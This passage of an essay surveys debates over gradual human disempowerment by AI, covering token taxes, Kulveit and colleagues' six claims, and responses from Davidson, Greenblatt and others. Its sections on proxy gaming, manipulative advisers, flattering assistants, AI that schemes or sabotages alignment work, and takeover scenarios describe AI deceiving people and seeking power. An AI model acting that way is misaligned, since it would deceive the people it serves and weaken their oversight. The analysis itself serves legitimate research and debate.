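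*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* summarises several of Dave Friedman's objections to a similar proposal. A token is not a unit of work or value, and AI companies design the software that splits text into tokens, so they could reduce the count without changing the service. The price of a token has been falling roughly 200-fold a year. A fixed charge of $1 per million tokens would be a tenth of a $10 price, but after one such fall, to $0.05, it would be twenty times the price.

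Taxing a percentage of the bill avoids most of these problems, because the tax falls with the price and no longer depends directly on the number of tokens. But it makes the token tax much like an ordinary sales tax on AI services. If prices kept falling that quickly, revenue would fall unless people used far more AI.

A bigger weakness is that Irwin and colleagues would exempt sales to businesses, to avoid discouraging investment. The couple with the plumbing-supply firm would pay the tax on their household assistant but not on the agent that replaced their warehouse manager. The tax would then miss much of the automation that was reducing revenue from taxes on work. The exemption would also hurt countries that import their AI. In the model from *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, token taxes largely miss the profits that foreign owners collect as licence fees, while a levy on AI revenue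 earned in the country reaches them. A percentage tax on local sales could work like that levy, but much less well if it exempted business customers.

Countries that tried it might also face retaliation. The United States has threatened tariffs over European taxes on digital services, which fall mostly on American companies. Irwin and colleagues suggest that a group of countries could resist such pressure better than one alone.

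American politicians have begun to propose such taxes. A September bill would spend the money on housing construction, infrastructure, child care and care for the elderly (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). According to Faivre and Cen (2026, *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*), Virginia has already approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. They also note that Congress can pass tax bills with a simple majority, which makes a tax easier to enact than many other rules for AI.

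Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass the law before they lose their incentive to do so. Yet they also suggest phasing the tax in only once AI profits reach "transformative levels", in response to the objection that it would discourage innovation. A legislature could do both by passing the tax now and having it begin at a later date or profit threshold. But the tax would then start just as the companies had the most money to lobby against it, and a later legislature could repeal it.

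Even a tax that worked perfectly would not make the state need its citizens. By Tilly's reasoning, it could make the problem worse, because a government that relied on token taxes would be funded much like an oil state. Senator Bernie Sanders has instead proposed a public fund, financed by a one-time tax that large AI companies would pay in stock. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the fund would pay dividends and finance housing and other public needs. The fund would give the public a stake in the companies, but citizens would still depend on the government to keep paying.

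A government could go further by giving the shares to citizens outright, much as Albus suggested, and then taxing the income from those shares. It would again have to ask citizens for money, and they would have a reason to watch how it spent that money. A government with obedient machines could still take the shares back, but seizing property from nearly every voter would be much harder to hide than letting a dividend fall behind the cost of living.

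## Whether people lose control even if every AI obeys

When a government uses obedient machines to take its citizens' shares, the person who gave the order is still in control. Kulveit and colleagues make the bolder claim that people could lose control even if every AI did what its developer or owner wanted, and that in the end the owners and ministers could lose it too. Several critics accept that most people might lose power but don't believe that the owners and ministers could.

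### Machines that pursue what people can measure

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, described an earlier version of the problem in *What failure looks like* (2019). It is much easier to train a machine to achieve results that people can measure. A company can easily count its sales but can't easily tell whether its customers' lives have improved. Christiano therefore expected companies and governments to set machines to pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want.

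Suppose a police force tells an AI system to reduce reported crime. At first the system helps officers catch burglars, as residents wanted. Once the easy gains are gone, the simplest way to cut reports further may be to make crimes harder to report and persuade residents that they are safe. Christiano imagined something similar happening to investors, who would own shares in ever more profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world, but their advisers would only manipulate them into believing they had succeeded.

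Today people often notice such failures and choose a better measure. Christiano feared that machines would eventually become too good at manipulation for human reasoning to keep up, and that people would slowly lose their ability to steer society. The second half of his essay is about AI systems that come to seek influence for its own sake, which could end in a sudden collapse. Kulveit and colleagues cited him as arguing that sudden disempowerment is unlikely, and a commenter pointed out that this leaves out half of what he wrote.

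Many researchers would call the machines Christiano describes misaligned, because they do what people trained them to do but not what people wanted. Kulveit and colleagues say their own argument would hold even if developers fixed this misalignment.

### The six claims

Their paper rests on six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly serve people at present, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
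2. People influence these systems explicitly, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems need human work and thought.
3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect each other, so a loss of human influence over one can cause losses in the others.
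6. If people lose influence over all of them, they will probably end up disempowered, perhaps so completely that they cannot feed themselves.

Kaczynski argued that people would lose control because they no longer understood the machines and could not live without them. The second and third claims add a danger that doesn't depend on lost skills. A country could keep a million people trained in farming, accounting and engineering, but they would have little bargaining power if nobody needed to hire them.

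These claims may also explain why people usually survive bad institutions. In a discussion of the paper, one participant said that governments need their citizens, which is why even terrible ones have mostly not starved or killed a large fraction of them. The famines under Stalin and Mao show that being needed is poor protection, but a government that needed nobody would have even less reason to end one.

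The fourth claim is easiest to see in a business that already profits from a bad habit. A video app may earn more if teenagers stay up until two in the morning. Its human designers can try only a limited number of ways to keep them awake, and some will object or talk to a journalist. An AI system told to increase viewing time could test thousands of versions a day, and it would be obeying its instructions.

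### How culture could turn against people

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as something that evolves, because people copy some beliefs, customs and stories more than others. An idea can spread without being good for people, but the harm it could do has been limited. The Shakers, an American religious community, gave up sex and dwindled from several thousand members in the nineteenth century to a handful. A society that gave up farming would disappear much faster.

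That limit depends on people doing the work. If machines grew the food and ran the factories, a society could adopt beliefs that were very bad for its members without becoming poorer or weaker than its rivals. AI systems would also write much of what people read and provide many people with company. They could produce new ideas faster than people could learn from the effects of the old ones.

The AI researcher Tom Davidson accepts that this limit would disappear, but in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* he argues that people would still be the audience for culture. If they had most of the money, they could refuse to pay for a culture that harmed them. If AI exploited some people, others would see them doing badly and copy people who were flourishing instead.

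Kulveit replied that this takes people's tastes as given, although many of them come from culture. For example, he said that people in India and Pakistan who run anonymous accounts on X could influence what Elon Musk thinks, even though he is more than ten million times richer. Davidson answered that people would own the AI systems that produced the culture. But a person who owns a few shares in a media company doesn't choose what it publishes, and the company may have to compete for clicks whatever its shareholders would like to read.

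Another participant compared AI-written culture to the French court before the Revolution. Aristocrats read Voltaire even though he attacked their privileges, because nobody on their own side was as witty. With AI, good writers would no longer be scarce. A group that paid for 1 per cent of all content might make it about as entertaining as the other 99 per cent, and people could choose whichever they preferred. This is a good reason to doubt that AI-written culture would win people over through volume alone. The argument is less reassuring if a few companies decide which content people see.

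### How one loss leads to others

People might try to protect their incomes through the state, or protect the state through a free press. Kulveit and colleagues think companies would use their wealth to influence the state and public opinion in their own favor. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend some of that profit on lobbying for weaker rules and persuading the public that the change is good, and the weaker rules then increase its profit. A state that depends on taxes from such companies has little reason to resist, and it could use AI to make its citizens less inclined to object.

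Davidson asked why the three systems wouldn't instead help each other keep serving people, since they start out doing so fairly well. Voters with good incomes can pay for good journalism, which helps them choose better governments, which protect their incomes.

Both could happen in the same society. Suppose people start with 100 points of influence, the maximum, over each of the economy, the state and culture. Influence over one system helps them defend the others, so each year they gain a tenth of the amount by which their influence exceeds 50. If it is below 50, they lose a tenth of the shortfall. Automation separately removes a fixed number of points in each system every year.

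If automation costs 3 points a year, people keep all their influence, because the systems can restore up to 5. If it costs 6, they lose almost everything within 25 years:

| Year | Influence over each system |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 5 | 94 |
| 10 | 84 |
| 12 | 79 |
| 15 | 68 |
| 20 | 43 |
| 25 | 2 |

If the society slowed automation after ten years, so that it again took away only 3 points a year, people would gradually regain influence. If it waited until year 12, they would keep losing influence, though very slowly at first. Below 80 points, the systems restore less than the 3 points a year that slow automation takes away.

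Davidson suggests that people could leave much of the problem until later, because a slow process would give them time to see what is going wrong and they would have powerful AI to help them respond. In the example, however, people have lost only about a sixth of their influence after ten years and could easily think there was no emergency, yet two years later the same remedy no longer works. The example's numbers are invented, and nobody knows whether real societies have such a threshold or how close to it they are.

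### Why presidents and chief executives would lose power too

Davidson thinks machines might well leave most people powerless, but he doesn't see how the few owners and officials in charge would lose control too. A few dozen people control the leading states and AI companies. If their AI systems obeyed them and told them the truth, they would know what was coming. They also deal with each other repeatedly, so each could punish anyone who broke an agreement. At worst, they could wait in a bunker while their AI systems competed for them, then take control of whatever the systems had won.

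Davidson guesses that, if developers solve the technical problem of alignment, everyone losing power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He presents these as rough notes after a couple of days' thought, so the figure is more an opinion than an estimate.

Kulveit answered that leaders have less control today than Davidson assumes. A chief executive who stopped pursuing growth might soon lose the job, so the person in charge often serves the institution more than it serves them. His example was Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Medieval kings had a large say in customs duties and could spend the money. The authority still collects taxes in the king's name, but he has almost no say in setting them or spending the revenue.

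David Duvenaud, who also co-wrote the paper, made a similar point in an interview with Robert Wiblin when he asked how kings who had once owned everything became figureheads with little freedom to act. For most of history, ordinary people had almost no control over their governments, and the interview's introduction summarises the paper's thesis as the possibility that democracy is "a brief historical blip".

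One critic replied that kings lost their power through force or the threat of it, not through gradual drift. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, and James II fled after an invasion. The American colonists fought a war, and the French executed Louis XVI. Later British kings gave up their remaining powers peacefully, knowing what had happened to the others. By analogy, AI systems would seize some countries by force and the rest would surrender, which is the usual takeover scenario. The kings also lost their power to other people who wanted it. If no AI system wants power, it is hard to say who would take it from humans as Parliament took it from the kings.

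To make his point about institutions, Kulveit asked whom a government's AI systems would obey. If the systems obeyed the president personally, the country would be on its way to dictatorship, and officials and citizens would fight the change. If they served the state, politicians might end up approving whatever the systems proposed. Davidson wondered why the politicians wouldn't see this coming and change the systems' goals. He also wondered why an AI system that served the state wouldn't protect its people, since protecting them is one of the state's formal purposes.

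One of the paper's authors sketched an answer in which a government builds an AI system slightly more capable than people and argues over its constitution, the document that sets out its aims. Some officials want it to put world peace first, while others want it to favour the country's own interests. Rival factions keep rewriting the text, and the system ends up with a muddle of aims that mostly promotes the growth of one power structure. The politics are believable, but the people who belonged to that structure would probably still have power, at least for a while. The scenario therefore explains better how most people would lose control than how everyone would.

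Leaders might also knowingly give up long-run control. A ruler could accept a century of wealth and power in exchange for letting an AI system take over afterward, and rivals might have to make similar deals to keep up. Davidson replied that the ruler would do better to hand over to an AI system that represented the ruler's interests. The deal makes sense only if no such system is available, or if such a system would be much less competitive than one with its own aims.

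### Whether good advice would be enough

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has made the most detailed case that obedient AI would prevent the worst outcomes. He focuses on *single-single alignment*, in which one AI system reliably serves one person or organisation. If achieving this added little to the cost of AI, he doesn't think gradual disempowerment would threaten humanity's existence.

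Greenblatt expects people to ask AI systems what would happen under a proposed way of running a company or a state. Shareholders who learned that it would leave them powerless would vote against it. They wouldn't need to care about anyone else or agree on a common plan, because each would want to keep their own power. Good representation would be cheap, so he expects that people who save enough will keep roughly their present share of wealth. Davidson adds that keeping today's population alive would cost very little, even if each person had up to eight children. Greenblatt worries more that a few people might use obedient AI to seize power from the rest.

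Fabien Roger, another AI safety researcher, wrote that the feedback between economy, culture and state seemed weak to him under three conditions: AI systems don't lie outrageously or tamper with measurements when their creators try to prevent it; no powerful society gives them strong rights, especially property rights, before it is fairly confident that they share human values; and there is no global war so desperate that people would risk destroying humanity to win it. Roger wasn't sure all three would hold. He put the chance that AI capable of replacing people would secretly scheme against them at perhaps 20 per cent. But he thought the failure of any condition would be dangerous for reasons well beyond gradual disempowerment, so it might be better to work on the conditions directly.

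He also asked for one concrete story in which each step was plausible and nobody ended up in charge. He wondered what would stop a politician from winning an election by promising to change course if everyone were starving while the economy built gold statues for AI gods.

One of the paper's authors replied that companies can do great harm by pursuing profit ruthlessly without lying outright. He expected the condition about rights to fail first, because competition would push people to give AI systems real decision-making power whatever the law said. He also doubted that knowing about a problem would be enough to fix it. A chief executive can close a department that is doing harm, but if every competitor is doing the same thing, closing it does little except reduce the company's profits.

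Other defenders of the paper pointed out that governments have had detailed scientific warnings about climate change for decades, and that AI companies continue to build systems they describe as dangerous. Roger thought the climate reports were less gloomy than this comparison implied. Either way, governments have taken some action on climate change, which shows that warnings can have slow and partial effects.

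Another exchange singled out the role of competition. Two teams, each made up of people and AI, compete for a week, and only the more powerful team survives. The people in team A tell their AI to make the team as powerful as possible. The people in team B give the same instruction but require that they stay in charge. Team A wins, and its people are no longer in charge.

Greenblatt answered that letting AI make the decisions is fine if people still get to spend the proceeds. Team A's people could hand over control for the week and take it back afterwards. The example counts against his view only if an AI system that will give control back is harder to build than one that won't, or if checking that it will takes time. The defender who proposed the example thought checking would take time, because proving that even a perfectly trustworthy AI system is trustworthy might take a lot of resources,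 and teams that skipped the proof would get ahead.

People also ignore good advice. The researcher Steven Byrnes proposes a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom": an AI system built to satisfy unwise people won't make them wise. Hugo Chávez could have consulted the world's best economists, who would have warned him against price controls in Venezuela. Early in the COVID pandemic, American officials obstructed testing. Byrnes doubts that anyone asked whether testing should be illegal. Junior officials would have asked what the standard procedure was, and senior ones which decision was least likely to embarrass them. An AI adviser could have answered both questions accurately without improving the policy.

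### What "aligned" means

Part of this dispute is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit thinks people could still lose power to AI that does what its developer wants and settles conflicts between the developer's wishes reasonably well. He agrees that people would not lose power if "aligned" means that AI does what humanity would want after long reflection. Davidson disagrees about the first case, so he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power.

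In the most distinctive version of the scenario, which lies between those cases, AI doesn't seek power but also doesn't fully serve its users. Davidson doubts this could last, because companies would put millions of AI systems to work on alignment, each thinking more than a hundred times as fast as a person. If the systems were reasonably well aligned, they would help make their successors better aligned. If they made no progress, they might be sabotaging the work, in which case the danger would be AI that seeks power.

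Davidson then tried to make the best case for the other side. He imagined about twenty leading AI companies spread over several rival blocs, with hundreds of smaller firms adapting their systems for customers. Customers prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant dangers, and they gradually decide that there is nothing wrong with an AI system spending resources on its own projects, even ones no person values. Those who want the truth invest carefully and keep some control, but they are a shrinking minority. The assistants in this story don't have to disobey anyone, because people choose to buy systems that serve them badly. Davidson found the story more convincing than he had expected, though he still thought only that it might be plausible.

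### A personal AI representative for everyone

Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend developing AI delegates that could argue for people's interests and keep up with faster competitors. If a bank overcharged a million customers by $20 each, nobody would hire a lawyer over it, but the customers' AI delegates could agree within minutes to bring a $20 million claim together.

Kulveit thinks such representatives would help but would not be enough, because companies and states would have them too. He imagines that individuals now have 60 per cent of the agency in the world, and corporations and states 20 per cent each. For individuals to keep their share, their AI systems would have to improve as fast as everyone else's. But a large company can pay for a better model and give it more computing time. In a lawsuit today, a company may have better lawyers than its opponent, but they are still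 human, and the opponent can sometimes outwit them. A cheap AI model would have much less chance against the best one available.

Companies could also change more by switching to AI. A company now relies on the thinking of many employees, who misunderstand each other and have other loyalties. With AI, it could share information instantly among systems built to work together. Kulveit would bet that uploading Google is easier than uploading a person. A million personal AI representatives would still serve a million people who want different things.

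One commenter proposed that a government give every citizen an equally capable AI representative and ban more powerful private ones. The representatives would debate under fixed rules in a parliament as large as the population. But Duvenaud expects governments to keep the most capable systems for themselves rather than give citizens AI that could organise a coup or an effective protest. Kulveit concludes that people would need something like a state that wanted to empower them, but the representatives were supposed to help secure such a state.

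The disagreement then depends on whether people would cooperate more easily or less easily if they all had smarter AI advisers. One of the paper's authors called this the crux and said he wasn't certain of the answer. In an arms race, AI diplomats might work out a treaty that human diplomats had missed. But the AI diplomats might also compete to make threats they couldn't take back. Or the weaker side might refuse a treaty it didn't understand, for fear of losing power under it later.

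He also imagined monkeys in a valuable forest beside a city, with human advocates who sincerely want to help them. The advocates can see companies and the government bidding for the land, but looking after monkeys earns them less than their rivals make. Eventually even monkeys that own index funds have to sell them, and then go broke paying rent. The example shows how people could lose even if their own representatives never betrayed them. But most humans in the city don't work for monkeys, so the comparison assumes that much of the AI economy would not work for people. Greenblatt argues that obedient AI would make that assumption false.

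### Whether people would fight back

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, published in August 2026, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues that gradual scenarios leave out much of how societies change. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the loss of control worse, but say little about feedback that would slow it. In his view, they treat people almost as onlookers and assume that AI-equipped security forces would hold off any revolution.

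Jedlička expects conflict. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. He imagines people who earn their living from AI on one side and people who have lost work or independence to it on the other. Workers who blame AI for their dismissal might join the second group even if the real cause was bad management. Countries would also take different paths, because the European Union, China and the United States have very different laws and institutions. A loss of control might therefore not be global.

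He uses *social singularity* to mean a point at which people's expectations of advanced AI change society enough to alter the course of the technology itself. This could happen before any dramatic technical breakthrough. A prediction that AI will take over could even turn out false because it provokes people to prevent the takeover.

This is a serious gap in the original argument, and the toy model with its steady loss of points has it too. But Jedlička's examples also support the claim that people have influence because others need them. The writers won limits on AI after nearly five months in which the studios could not get new scripts. The textile workers were easier to replace, and Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death and sent in thousands of soldiers. Jedlička accepts that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades, and that events might follow the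 gradual scenario for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out. By then, people would have lost much of the leverage that the writers had. Resistance is therefore most likely to work early, when fewer people see a reason for it.

### Three different losses of control

People who argue about gradual disempowerment often have different outcomes in mind.

| Outcome | Who decides in the end | What would have to be true |
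|---|---|---|
| Most people lose power to a few | Some owners, officials or AI developers | Machines do most of the work and obey those few people, and nothing forces them to share power |
| Everyone loses power to machines | AI systems with aims of their own | Machines do most of the work, and they either pursue aims that people don't share or receive wealth and authority as a gift; people cannot take control back |
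| Everyone loses power to processes that nobody controls | Nobody | Machines do most of the work and obey firms and state agencies; competition removes any leader who puts people first, and leaders cannot agree to stop even with good advice |

Rule by a few requires the least. It has many precedents, and obedient machines would make it easier.

If every AI obeys, machines can rule only if people choose to let them. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes several senses in which AI could disempower humanity, and concludes that the most radical forms require AI to become extremely powerful. He considers the case that AI will become that powerful to be speculative. His subject is takeover, but the same caution applies to machines that people willingly give power to.

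Kulveit and colleagues need the last outcome to defend their boldest claim, and it is the hardest to establish. Competition has to be so fierce that even the winners cannot keep anything for themselves, and nobody in the exchange gave a concrete example of this happening to people with truthful and obedient AI. The argument is stronger if AI serves its owners slightly badly or is expensive to check, but then it no longer depends on obedient machines alone.

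Combining these outcomes into one estimate can make people seem to disagree more than they do. One participant in the debate put the chance of something like gradual disempowerment, extreme concentration of power or the loss of democracy at about 40 per cent. If Davidson's ratio of ten to one applied to that figure, rule by a few would account for about 36 percentage points and a loss of power by everyone for about 4. Somebody could therefore be very worried about the combined risk and still think it unlikely that everyone will lose power.

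Duvenaud has suggested that the problem may be part of alignment, or an extension of it. He wrote that AI agents aligned to one person or organisation would at some point start working on the problem of gradual disempowerment for that person or organisation. His view is fairly close to Greenblatt's, although he is less confident that the agents would succeed.

### Measuring and slowing the process

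Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure how much influence people are losing. They suggest tracking AI's share of national income separately from those of labour and capital, because a falling labour share does not by itself show how much AI is responsible. Researchers could also track how much of popular culture AI produces and how well legislators still understand the laws they pass.

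Some of this work has begun. *Who's in Charge?* gives figures for individual conversations, but these cannot show whether a whole society is losing control. Duvenaud has described plans for a Gradual Disempowerment Index that would track people's loss of agency over time. He has also described language models trained only on text from before a certain date, such as 1950. Researchers can test how well such a model predicts what happened next, which helps them judge how far to trust similar forecasts about present policies. He says the research is at an early stage and considers it much less ready for new researchers to join than work on AI that deceives its developers.

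An index would also need a realistic starting point, because researchers who assumed that people once had full control would blame AI for limits that existed before it. Today, for example, a majority of citizens in a democracy cannot reliably get a particular company to switch off a data centre, because the law protects the company and the process is slow.

To slow the process, Kulveit and colleagues propose requiring human oversight of important decisions and limiting what AI may own. They would tax income from AI, partly to subsidise human participation, and encourage people to disapprove of AI that acts with too little accountability. They also want faster and more representative democratic procedures. The American proposals to tax AI mostly aim to fund public spending, which would not by itself keep people involved in decisions.

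Davidson objects to keeping people in charge of decisions for its own sake. He thinks that once there is strong evidence that AI is deeply aligned, insisting on human decisions would be like letting a ten-year-old make them. Restrictions could also take a lot of resources. Duvenaud compares a civilisation that polices its most competitive agents to a body that uses resources to fight cancer. A country that imposed restrictions alone might fall behind its rivals, so they depend on international cooperation, which is expected to fail in this scenario.

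Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. Researchers could test some of the open questions fairly cheaply. Kulveit's research group tried to study how AI systems of different ability bargain with each other, which would help show whether a cheap AI representing one person could bargain effectively against a company's best model. The group cut the work back to almost nothing because it couldn't get enough money for engineers and computing.

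## Whether a well-kept life would be a loss

Suppose machines run everything and nobody can take control back, but everyone has a good house, good food and excellent doctors. People would live at the machines' discretion, which is step 7 of the argument. In Minsky's view, they would be lucky.

Comparing such a life to a pet's implies that the keeper is far stronger than those it keeps, means well, makes every decision that matters, and may breed or alter them to suit itself. All four are true of the owner of a much-loved Labrador, who chooses its food, decides whether it will ever have puppies, and picks the day of its death if it falls badly ill. But they don't have to go together. A well-meaning surgeon has complete power over a patient under anaesthetic, but only for an afternoon and with the patient's consent. Step 7 requires only that the machines be stronger and make the decisions.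 The pet comparison also assumes that they would be kind, which is a separate question.

### Pets, horses, cattle and wild animals

Butler mentioned "the horse and the dog" together, but people keep most horses and most dogs for different reasons, and the reason affects what happens to an animal when circumstances change.

| Animal | Why people keep it | What the comparison predicts for humans |
|---|---|---|
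| Pet dog | Affection | Good care while the affection lasts, in whatever numbers the machines like |
| Working horse | Its labour | Decent care while human work pays for itself, then a steep fall in numbers |
| Farmed cow | Its milk and meat | Large numbers and poor lives |
| Wild animal | Nobody keeps it | Freedom on whatever land the machines don't want |

*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports that Elon Musk still expects people to become "like pet Labradors". Their owners' affection protects pets well in ordinary times, but less well in a crisis. According to the historian Hilda Kean, Londoners had about 400,000 cats and dogs killed in the first week of September 1939, roughly a quarter of the city's total. No bombs had fallen, and the government had not ordered the killing. Many owners expected air raids and food shortages,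 and thought they were being kind.

Working horses lost their place because of cost. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in the late 1910s and about 3 million by 1960. In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief warned that people would lose their importance in production as horses had in farming, where tractors first reduced their role and then eliminated it. The economic historian Gregory Clark pointed out that a horse could always have kept its job at some wage, but that wage no longer paid for its feed. American horses and mules had eaten the produce of roughly a quarter of the country's cropland, so a farmer who bought a tractor could sell crops that would have fed the team.

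The United States now has between 6 and 7 million horses, mostly for riding, shows and racing. In effect, some horses became pets, but people keep only about a quarter as many as they once did.

Kulveit and colleagues prefer to compare people with factory-farmed cattle, which get their food and shelter from systems they can't understand or change. Financial markets, for example, might likewise become too fast and complex for people to take part in. Cattle also show that being useful is not always a protection. The world has about 1.5 billion of them because people want beef and milk, but that demand hasn't made their lives good. Humans might end up in a similar position if machines had a use for them that didn't require them to be well. Kulveit and colleagues suggest, for instance, that AI-driven movements might treat people as a resource in cultural battles that people struggle to understand.

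Wild animals are the best guide to how people would fare if machines were indifferent to them. Few people wish gorillas any harm, but gorillas are endangered, partly because people want their forests for farms, timber and mines. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo estimated in 2018 that wild mammals make up only about 4 per cent of all mammals by weight, with humans and livestock the rest. People would also have trouble living on spare land, because their farms already take up nearly half of the world's habitable land, and a growing machine economy would soon have a use for some of it.

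### Why a machine would keep people at all

Butler's machines would be kind because they needed people. Bales applies that kind of reasoning to increasingly capable AI systems that seek power and don't care whether humans flourish. Such systems would have reason to control people, both to use their labour and to stop them from interfering. But very weak systems could not control anyone, and very strong ones would gain little from human labour and face little threat from human anger. Both reasons therefore apply only to systems of middling ability, in what Bales calls the "Goldilocks zone".

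If AI improves gradually, it will probably pass through that zone, and people might be like working horses for a while and like wild animals afterwards. Bales also considers that the zone may not exist, because any system able to control people might already be able to do without them. Machines that had no use for people might leave them alone, but they would also have one less reason to avoid harming people while rebuilding the world for other purposes.

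Even within the zone, machines might do better by trading with people than by forcing them, because people could retaliate, including with AI systems of their own. But trade protects people only while they have something to sell.

Keeping people might at least take only a small share of a much larger economy's energy. If 8 billion people each used 5 kilowatts, a little more than the average European does now, they would need 40 terawatts, about twice humanity's present consumption. In an economy that used a hundred times as much energy as today's, 40 terawatts would be 2 per cent of the total. A machine might provide that much if it cared about people even slightly, but otherwise it would have no reason to provide any.

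Once machines no longer need people, there has to be another reason for machines to keep them. Unlike animals, people might be able to supply that reason, either by building it into the machines, as Hinton hopes to do with a maternal instinct, or by using the law to make machines provide for people.

### Where the comparison fails

Unlike dogs, people are designing their possible keepers, so they can try to choose the keepers' motives. If they succeed, this would protect them better than anything else could, because a machine that reliably cared about people, including their freedom as well as their comfort, would need no other reason to look after them. But present methods of alignment are imperfect, and machines may design their own successors. Even a machine that wants people to be happy, as its developers intended, could treat them much as Williamson's humanoids did.

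Unlike the horses that tractors replaced, people also hold legal title to land, houses and companies, which could support them if their labor were no longer needed. Title is a strong protection while courts and police enforce it, but it has often failed against a much stronger party. Congress took the Black Hills from the Sioux in 1877, after prospectors found gold there, even though an 1868 treaty had guaranteed them the land. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million in compensation, but the Sioux have refused the money because they want the land back.

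People, unlike cattle, can petition a parliament. In Britain, more than 70 members of both houses asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban on superintelligence (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government replied that a ban was not the right approach. Eleven weeks later Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*), and he called on other nations to support that principle. This is much less than a ban, but campaigners can hold him to it. Organising like this protects people best while governments still need their support.

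Finally, people can see what may be coming, but that helps only if they think they can do something about it. In *Handing over humanity* (2026), Ruxandra Teslo recalls a conversation with a man who builds AI at one of the big laboratories. He expected humanity to lose power permanently to an AI he hoped would be benevolent. He didn't prefer this outcome, but he couldn't see any other, and he feared extinction more.

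These protections also depend on each other. People have to understand what a machine is doing to correct its design, prove that it has taken someone's property, or know what to protest about. If they lost that understanding, they could lose most of the four protections at once.

### The case that it would be no catastrophe

Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, has argued that gradual, peaceful disempowerment could be good from an impartial point of view. Like Millidge, he starts from the aristocrats who lost influence during the Industrial Revolution, but he asks whether that loss was bad. Few people now think it was. Many aristocrats went on living well, and most other people ended up better off.

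Barnett thinks AI systems might also have interests that matter morally. If they do, he sees no good reason to favour minds made of cells over minds made of silicon, and would instead distinguish minds that can feel from those that can't. People are glad when their children grow up and pursue goals of their own, as long as they do it peacefully and lawfully, and he would extend the same attitude to AI. Humans would live off their property, as retired people do now.

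The conclusion depends heavily on whether machines can feel. If they can't, people would lose power and nobody would benefit. Even if they can, most of the AI systems that would benefit do not exist yet, whereas the aristocrats' tenants and servants already existed and had a claim to better treatment. This difference may not matter to someone who thinks it is good to create as many happy beings as possible, but it probably makes the comparison much weaker for someone who thinks people mainly owe something to those who already exist.

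A critic asked what acting lawfully would mean once humans had lost power, including power over the law. Barnett replied that every individual is already extremely weak compared with the rest of society, which could easily rob or kill any one person. Yet most people don't live in fear of this, because the law protects them. A commenter then asked whether chimpanzees could ever have set up a law to keep humans out of their forests.

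Barnett describes well how law works among people, but law protects them partly because they are roughly equal. A shopkeeper wants the police to stop robberies in other shops because she could be the next victim. Machines that no human could rob or hurt would need some other reason to maintain the laws that protect humans.

A simpler argument doesn't require machines to feel anything. In a comment on an essay from the research organisation Forethought, a reader points out that most people already have almost no political power but may still have plenty of say over their own lives, and might have more say over them under a benevolent emperor. Someone with one vote among 50 million would hardly notice losing it, and might gladly exchange it for a four-day weekend and a cure for her arthritis. But 50 million votes together can remove a government, so people would give up something important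 if they all made this exchange, even if each had good reason to.

### Living at a kind master's mercy

The philosopher Philip Pettit gives the clearest account of what they would have given up. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that freedom requires more than being left alone. A slave with a kind master might do as he likes every day, but only because the master allows it. He has to watch the master's moods and stay on good terms with him. Pettit calls this condition domination and considers the slave unfree even if the master never gives an order.

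In Pettit's view, a tax office interferes with people constantly but doesn't dominate them if they can contest its decisions and control the government behind it. By this standard, machines could do nearly all the work of governing without dominating anyone, provided that people could effectively overrule them, which the well-kept people at the start of this section could not do. Bales thinks that machines with enough military and economic power would plausibly dominate people in this sense even if they never used that power.

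He also distinguishes two other ways people could be disempowered. *Incapacitation* is the loss of the ability to build a good life, for example by finding food, shelter, friends and meaningful things to do. *Disenfranchisement* is humanity's loss of influence over the direction of civilisation. A well-kept population might avoid incapacitation almost entirely while being completely disenfranchised. Whether people call such a life a utopia or a catastrophe usually depends on whether they are thinking about incapacitation or disenfranchisement.

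Some power over others does not disempower them. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where. The players agreed to this, and the coach uses the power to improve their skills and careers. A generation of humans might agree to let machines govern on similar terms. But unlike players, who can leave the team, that generation might be unable to end the arrangement, and its descendants might be bound by it without having agreed.

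Pettit's argument doesn't fully cover gradual disempowerment. He holds that a person, company or other agent can dominate somebody, but a mere system can't. If people lost control to competition among machines and nobody was in charge, there might be no master to object to. Kulveit and colleagues raise a different objection that applies even then. They say that even if living standards never fell, humanity would suffer "an enormous loss of human potential", because it could no longer direct resources towards ends of its own choosing. People who wanted to restore a rainforest might find that the economy was using the land and energy for calculations no human could follow.

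How much would be lost depends on what the potential was for. Barnett could say that very little had been lost if machines used the resources to do something wonderful. Kulveit and colleagues themselves write that a future in which human culture flourished at the margins of a machine culture would not be obviously bad. They compare it to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists now have better tools and wider audiences than ever but whose cultures have little influence over the countries they live in. Many members of those peoples care a great deal about that loss of influence, even when the art is thriving.

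### If the goodwill ended

The practical objection to depending on kind machines is that they may not stay kind. Suppose that each year there is a one in a thousand chance that they stop caring about people, perhaps because of a faulty update or a change in their values. The chance that they would keep caring for a century is about 90 per cent, but for a thousand years it is only about 37 per cent.

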